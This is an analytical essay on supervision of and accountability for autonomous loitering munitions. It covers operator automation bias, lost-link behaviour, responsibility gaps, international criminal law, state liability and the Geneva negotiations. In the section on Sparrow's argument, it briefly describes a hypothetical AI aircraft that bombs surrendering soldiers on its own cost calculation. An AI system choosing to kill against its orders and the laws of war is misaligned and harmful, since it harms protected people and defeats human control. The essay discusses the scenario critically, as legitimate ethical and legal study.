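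The test was also easier than supervising a drone because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a drone operator may first see a vehicle with a box around it labelled "launcher". An interface could hide the label until the operator has identified the vehicle, though this would take up some of the 7.5 seconds.

The experiment did not test whether people notice an error without a prompt, which an operator must do when a drone will attack unless stopped. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when the automation is consistently very accurate. More accurate recognition software may therefore leave its supervisor less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

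### Nominal or real supervision

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 loitering munitions. Manufacturers advertised that the operators of most of them approve each strike, watch through a two-way link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting and growing range and endurance may still make human control "more nominal than meaningful". They want states to keep humans directly assessing each targeting decision in real time.

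Bode and Watts's concern is reasonable, but they acknowledge that public sources reveal little about how well operators exercise control. A brochure may list a weapon's abort button but not how often operators press it in time. Armed forces could measure this by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

People who are more optimistic about supervision want to change the operator's job. *GURU* (2026) argues that operators should set the mission's purpose and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions instead of piloting continuously. It cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite positioning. This change would reduce the operator's workload, but the software would have to detect an exception, such as a bus beside the launcher, before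 the operator could handle it.

Good displays can help people notice such things for themselves. To test what six expert pilots had noticed, *FleetScape* (2026) froze a drone-fleet task and asked them which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones were likely to stop within a minute. The same method could test whether a carrier's crew know which munition is closest to a village.

There is a good case that a trained operator can stop a strike in time when they supervise only one or two munitions, see the surroundings clearly and have to approve each attack. But none of these experiments shows that one person can properly check dozens of strikes in a few minutes.

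### What the drone does when the link fails

No interface helps once the link is gone, so designers and planners have to decide in advance what the drone will do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) raises the same question about drone swarms for crisis management. There are four main options for an armed drone:

| Behaviour | Military cost | What it preserves of the human decision |
|---|---|---|
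| Return | The drone must save energy for the flight back, and troops must recover an armed drone | Nothing is attacked without approval, and the operator can try again |
| Self-destruct | The munition is lost, and an enemy can defeat the attack by jamming it | Nothing is attacked without approval, provided the drone explodes somewhere safe |
| Attack only a pre-selected target | The drone may miss a target that has moved | A person's choice of target, but not the chance to cancel |
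| Continue searching | The drone may waste itself on a decoy, but jamming alone does not stop it | Only the target profile and the limits of the mission |

Returning home after losing the link is more practical for a carrier than for a released munition. The Gogol-M's small drones can fly only 10–20 km, so if they were released 300 km from home, they could at best fly back towards the carrier and try to restore the link.

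If munitions self-destruct when they lose their signal, the enemy can stop any attack by jamming it. CSIS reports a low success rate for drones without autonomous navigation, which gives a rough idea of how much depending on a signal reduces the chance of success.

Attacking only pre-selected targets avoids much of that problem, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive made this the default for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It works best against stationary targets, because a drone sent to attack a mobile launcher must abort if the launcher has moved. Even with a stationary target, nobody can cancel the attack if civilians arrive, although the legal duty to cancel may still apply.

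Planners can choose a different response to a lost link for each stage of the mission. If the carrier loses its link before release, it could keep its munitions and turn back. A munition that loses its link while searching could climb for two minutes to look for a signal, then dive into a place planners had chosen as likely to be empty. If the link failed only after an operator had approved an attack on a particular launcher, the munition could finish the attack, but only within the next 30 seconds, before the operator's information became badly outdated.

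When jamming is intermittent, these rules would keep a human choosing the target, with a moderate loss of effectiveness. Under constant jamming, the carrier would never release anything, and the Gogol-M could not return with its load from beyond about 100 km either. Armed forces that expect such jamming will therefore have a strong incentive to let their munitions keep searching.

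## Who answers for an unlawful strike

A munition that keeps searching after its link fails may hit the wrong target. Suppose that on the launcher mission, one of the drones loses its link, keeps searching, and flies over a country bus with drainpipes on its roof rack. From above, the bus matches the target profile of a long vehicle with a row of tubes on top, so the drone dives and kills eleven passengers.

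| Decision point | Who acted | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Developer | In tests, the software had mistaken some lorries carrying pipes for launchers. An annex to the test report mentions this. |
| Mission approval | Commander and planner | A launcher was in the area the day before, and a bus route crosses it. Neither had read the annex. |
| Carrier launch | Launch crew | The aircraft was working and the approval was still valid. They knew nothing about the profile. |
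| Release | Nobody, at a place the planner had entered | The planner knew that the carrier's navigation could drift. |
| Target selection | Nobody | |
| Final attack or abort | Nobody, but the developer had written an abort rule | The developer knew that the rule looked for people in the open, not inside vehicles. |

The strike probably violated the law, because the planner could have read the annex and the commander could have kept the drones away from the bus route. The deaths alone do not make it unlawful, since attackers who take every feasible precaution and reasonably believe that a target is military may be mistaken without breaking the law.

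### Sparrow's argument

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a problem with machines that learn while in use. If their makers and operators cannot predict what such machines will do, he argued, it is unfair to hold those people responsible for it. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

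1. It is wrong to use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

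Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the dead and for their families, who are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war have no culprit, for instance when a shell has a flaw that no inspection could have found, but distinguishes such accidents from weapons that make deaths for which nobody is responsible normal. He puts anti-personnel mines in that category because nobody decides whom they kill.

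The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the premise harder to apply to the launcher drones. If the drones hit real launchers 49 times out of 50, and the commander answers for those strikes, one blameless accident would not make the drones like mines. Another such accident might not be blameless, because once an army knows its drones mistake drainpipes for launch tubes, the next commander who sends them over a bus route is taking a known risk.

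Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers. If they warned the buyer about a fault, the people who use the weapon anyway take on the responsibility. And if the machine learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. But a warning only moves the responsibility to someone else, and a line in an annex is a poor warning. The comparison with parents does not fit the bus case, since the drone's software did not change after delivery. The software had learned to identify pipes as a launcher from its training pictures rather than from a rule someone wrote, but the developer could test for this fault and did.

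The third premise is the most disputed. Armed forces usually hold that an officer who launches a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as an officer firing long-range artillery does. Sparrow thinks this may be good enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for machines that choose targets in a fuller sense, because the orders they receive influence their actions but don't determine them.

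He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be responsible for what they do. This comparison seems to count against him. Most people blame an officer more for sending children into battle, because the children cannot answer for what happens there. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Uehiro Centre, 2017), Michael Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The commander in the bus case chose the area, the hours and a weapon with a documented fault, though not the bus itself.

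Armed forces could also assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept before anyone used the weapon. A general who had accepted responsibility for every drone might well insist on smaller search areas. But if a strike went wrong despite everyone's care, imprisoning the general would be unjust, and Sparrow objects to this kind of unfairness to officers. The proposal works better for penalties such as resignation, which people already accept for failures that were not their fault.

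Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposing view. The dispute hardly matters for the loitering munition that hit the bus, because it destroyed itself on impact.

Even on Sparrow's view, the bus case probably does not involve a responsibility gap. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that matches camera images to a profile is much closer to those weapons than to an aircraft with its own reasons for killing prisoners. A munition that could revise its own aims during a mission would be a harder case.

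### Many hands

Several people share the blame in the bus case. The developer put an important finding in an annex, the planner did not read it, and the commander did not ask about civilian vehicles. Any one of them could have saved the passengers, and each can blame the other two. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for the harm, because several people contributed and it is hard to say how much each of them should answer for.

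Strikes by crewed aircraft can also end without criminal charges. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had coordinates for a different building, but their equipment pointed them to an open field. They then looked for a building that matched the description they had been given and found the hospital. The aircraft's data link had also failed. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

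Nesting makes the problem of many hands much worse. The carrier and the munition may have different makers, and a third company may supply the recognition software. If the bus was 2 km outside the approved area, the carrier's navigation is also a cause. The munition's maker can say that its product was never meant to search there, and the carrier's maker can say that the carrier did not select the bus as a target.

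Nesting also makes a true responsibility gap somewhat more likely, because two machines can fail together in ways that neither does alone. But engineers can test the pair, and if they did not, someone is at fault for approving it untested. Most apparent gaps in nested systems are therefore probably cases where many people share responsibility.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility. This is a good answer for the planner and the commander, especially if one officer understands both machines and answers for the pair, as the tracing condition requires. But it usually doesn't cover a civilian developer, who is outside the chain in most cases.

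### Blame for the nearest operator

When many people share responsibility, investigators may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, called that person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

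One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Many accounts blamed the control room staff for not noticing an open valve. But a light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the order to close the valve, which was stuck open.

Criminal cases can follow the same pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had a basis, because the driver had been watching a video on a phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

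If an operator orders the carrier to release its drones and one of them destroys a bus, that order is the last human act before the explosion. The log will contain the operator's name and the exact second of the order, whereas the record of how a developer chose the training images may be two years old and held by another company. The operator may have seen only the carrier's position on a map. An armed force could protect operators from unfair blame, and find out more about what went wrong, by recording what was on the operator's screen and how long they had to decide.

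### Intent and knowledge in war crimes

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge for most crimes. The accused must mean to cause a consequence, such as a death, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeals judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so carelessness is normally not enough.

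The commander wanted to destroy launchers and did not expect the drones to hit a bus, so the strike was not the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but knowing that there is a small risk of a mistake falls far short of that.

The legal position is less clear when a commander releases many munitions. If each munition had an independent 2 per cent chance of a wrongful strike, releasing 300 would carry a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one. The commander might well know that civilians would die, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage.

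Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that a prosecution is unlikely when a weapon kills unforeseeably with nobody watching, because criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He asks who intended the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

This argument is strong for the bus but weaker for the petrol station. If Ukrainian investigators are right, a person programmed the drone to attack the station. Intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime whether or not anyone intended to kill. If the station was civilian and that person knew it, the drone's selection of a particular tank is no defence, though identifying the person is the harder problem.

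The choice of weapon can also be evidence of intent. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from the distance at which they were fired, and considered this when deciding that he had deliberately attacked civilians. A court could reason similarly about a commander who sent drones with the target profile "any moving vehicle" over a busy town. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi on his quadcopters: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A remark like that would help the prosecution of someone who launched such a weapon into an area where they knew civilians lived.

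Some courts could also convict for recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish certain "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilful" includes recklessness. If the commander had read the annex and sent the drones over the bus route anyway, a national court using this standard might convict. But the commander never read it and was probably only negligent.

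Older legal rules cover crimes that people commit through others. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, who surveys doctrines that might apply to autonomous weapons. These doctrines could help when someone deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians, but they do not establish the intent that is missing in the bus case.

Developers are harder still to convict. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) asks whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be accomplices to war crimes. Under Article 25 of the Statute, a person who supplies the means for a crime is an accomplice only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the developer had no such purpose. There must also be a crime to assist, so if the commander committed none, the developer cannot be an accomplice.

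### Command responsibility

Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's, so Article 28 may look like a promising way to assign responsibility for unlawful strikes by autonomous weapons.

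Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and, for civilian superiors, "subordinates", and both terms mean people who can commit crimes. A drone has no intent in the legal sense, so it cannot commit a war crime for its commander to prevent. The commander also cannot punish it or hand it over to prosecutors. A court that treated the drone as a subordinate would in effect be creating a new crime of negligent use of a weapon. There is a fair case for such a crime, but states should create it openly.

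Article 28 still applies to the people involved in using the machine. If a junior officer deliberately loaded a target profile that matches buses, and a general heard about it and did nothing, the general could be liable for the officer's crime.

### State responsibility and war torts

Holding a state responsible is easier because nobody has to find a guilty individual. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The families of the bus passengers, or their government, would need to show that the munition belonged to that state and that its forces broke a rule, for example by skipping a feasible precaution. The state could not avoid liability by blaming the software, since its forces chose to use it.

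The main difficulty is finding somewhere to bring the claim. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 to record claims for damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the register does not itself pay compensation.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes treating serious violations of international humanitarian law as torts, which are civil wrongs for which victims can claim compensation, and holding states liable for them even if no one can be convicted of a crime.

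War torts would suit the bus case well. The victims' families would not need to work out which of three companies and two planning teams was most at fault, and a state that had to pay would have a reason to find out. But if the families still had to prove a failure of precautions, war torts would add little to ordinary state responsibility. They would help most if the state were liable for the strike on the bus itself, however careful the attackers had been. States that use these weapons would have to agree to that, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

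### Logs from both machines

Each of these routes depends on different evidence:

| Route | Who could be liable for the bus | What someone must prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Commander or planner, but probably not on these facts | Intent and knowledge, or recklessness in some courts | Test report, mission file, messages |
| Command responsibility | A superior, if a person under them committed a crime | That the superior knew or should have known, and failed to act | Reports of earlier wrongful strikes |
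| State responsibility | The state | That the munition was its own and its forces broke a rule | Both machines' logs, test report, mission file |
| War tort, as proposed | The state | That its weapon committed a serious violation | Both machines' logs, wreckage |

The carrier's log should show its route, when it lost contact, what triggered the release and which target profile it passed to the munition. The munition's log should show the camera image, how closely the bus matched the profile and whether the abort rule ran. Investigators need both logs, because with only the munition's they might conclude that the recognition software failed, when the main cause was that the carrier released the munition in the wrong place.

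Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in saying that nobody can verify what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions, even afterwards. But armies have good reason to encrypt their drones or erase the data, to keep an enemy from studying the recognition software.

Before launch, a unit could store a sealed copy of the munition's software, target profile and mission file as evidence. After the strike, investigators could run the software on pictures of the bus to see whether it misclassifies the pipes as launch tubes. This test would not prove what the camera recorded that morning, but storing the copy needs no radio link and reveals nothing to the enemy. Because the army under suspicion would hold the copy, an independent body should keep another.

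### Accountability in the Geneva text

The elements that states adopted in September include measures on responsibility and accountability, as the Chair confirmed when he presented the report at the United Nations. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained five:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, because machines cannot take over either burden.
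- States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- States should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.
- States must take steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

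The measure on incidents is the most useful for the bus case, because it would require an investigation even if nobody was suspected of a crime. It was also among the most contested. By 3 September it no longer included the words on investigating, reporting and acting. The Chair told delegates that he had reduced the paragraph to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Britain pointed out that the sentence no longer gave the purpose of the mechanisms, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States did not regard the measure as an existing legal obligation and wanted "need to" instead of "must". Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama wanted to keep "must".

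Delegates also argued about where the duty to suppress violations should apply. Türkiye wanted to limit it to a state's own territory. That limit could exclude a crew that launched a carrier from occupied land, even though the crew's own government would be best placed to investigate.

A separate paragraph addressed records, asking for weapons to be "traceable". Pakistan said that it could not see how to ensure accountability without traceability. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the provision, and Israel objected that the standard was unclear. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the American and Russian delegations had "predictable" and "reliable" removed on the last day. "Traceable" was in the same disputed provision, so it may have been removed too. Pakistan had the better argument, because a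 government can accept responsibility in principle with little consequence if nobody can reconstruct what its drones did.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also criticises the adopted text for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. The omission matters especially for nested weapons, because their makers may be the only people who know how each part fails.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This claim is plausible for punishing individuals, because it is hard to blame people for what they could not influence. But it is too broad for states, which can owe compensation for a strike that no individual controlled. Campaigners who treat accountability and control as inseparable may neglect remedies for cases where control has already failed.

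### Investigations and prosecutions so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecution over a strike by an autonomous drone is publicly known. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forensic teams examined the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. The teams have published findings on the drone's equipment and software but have not publicly identified whoever chose the petrol station.

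The ICC could in principle take up the case, since it has jurisdiction over war crimes that Russians commit in Ukraine. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Because those attacks formed a long campaign against the same kind of target, the judges did not need to know who had programmed each missile. Prosecutors might build a similar case from repeated drone attacks on petrol stations. A single strike on a bus would show no such pattern, so they would probably need the mission file, which only the attacking army has.
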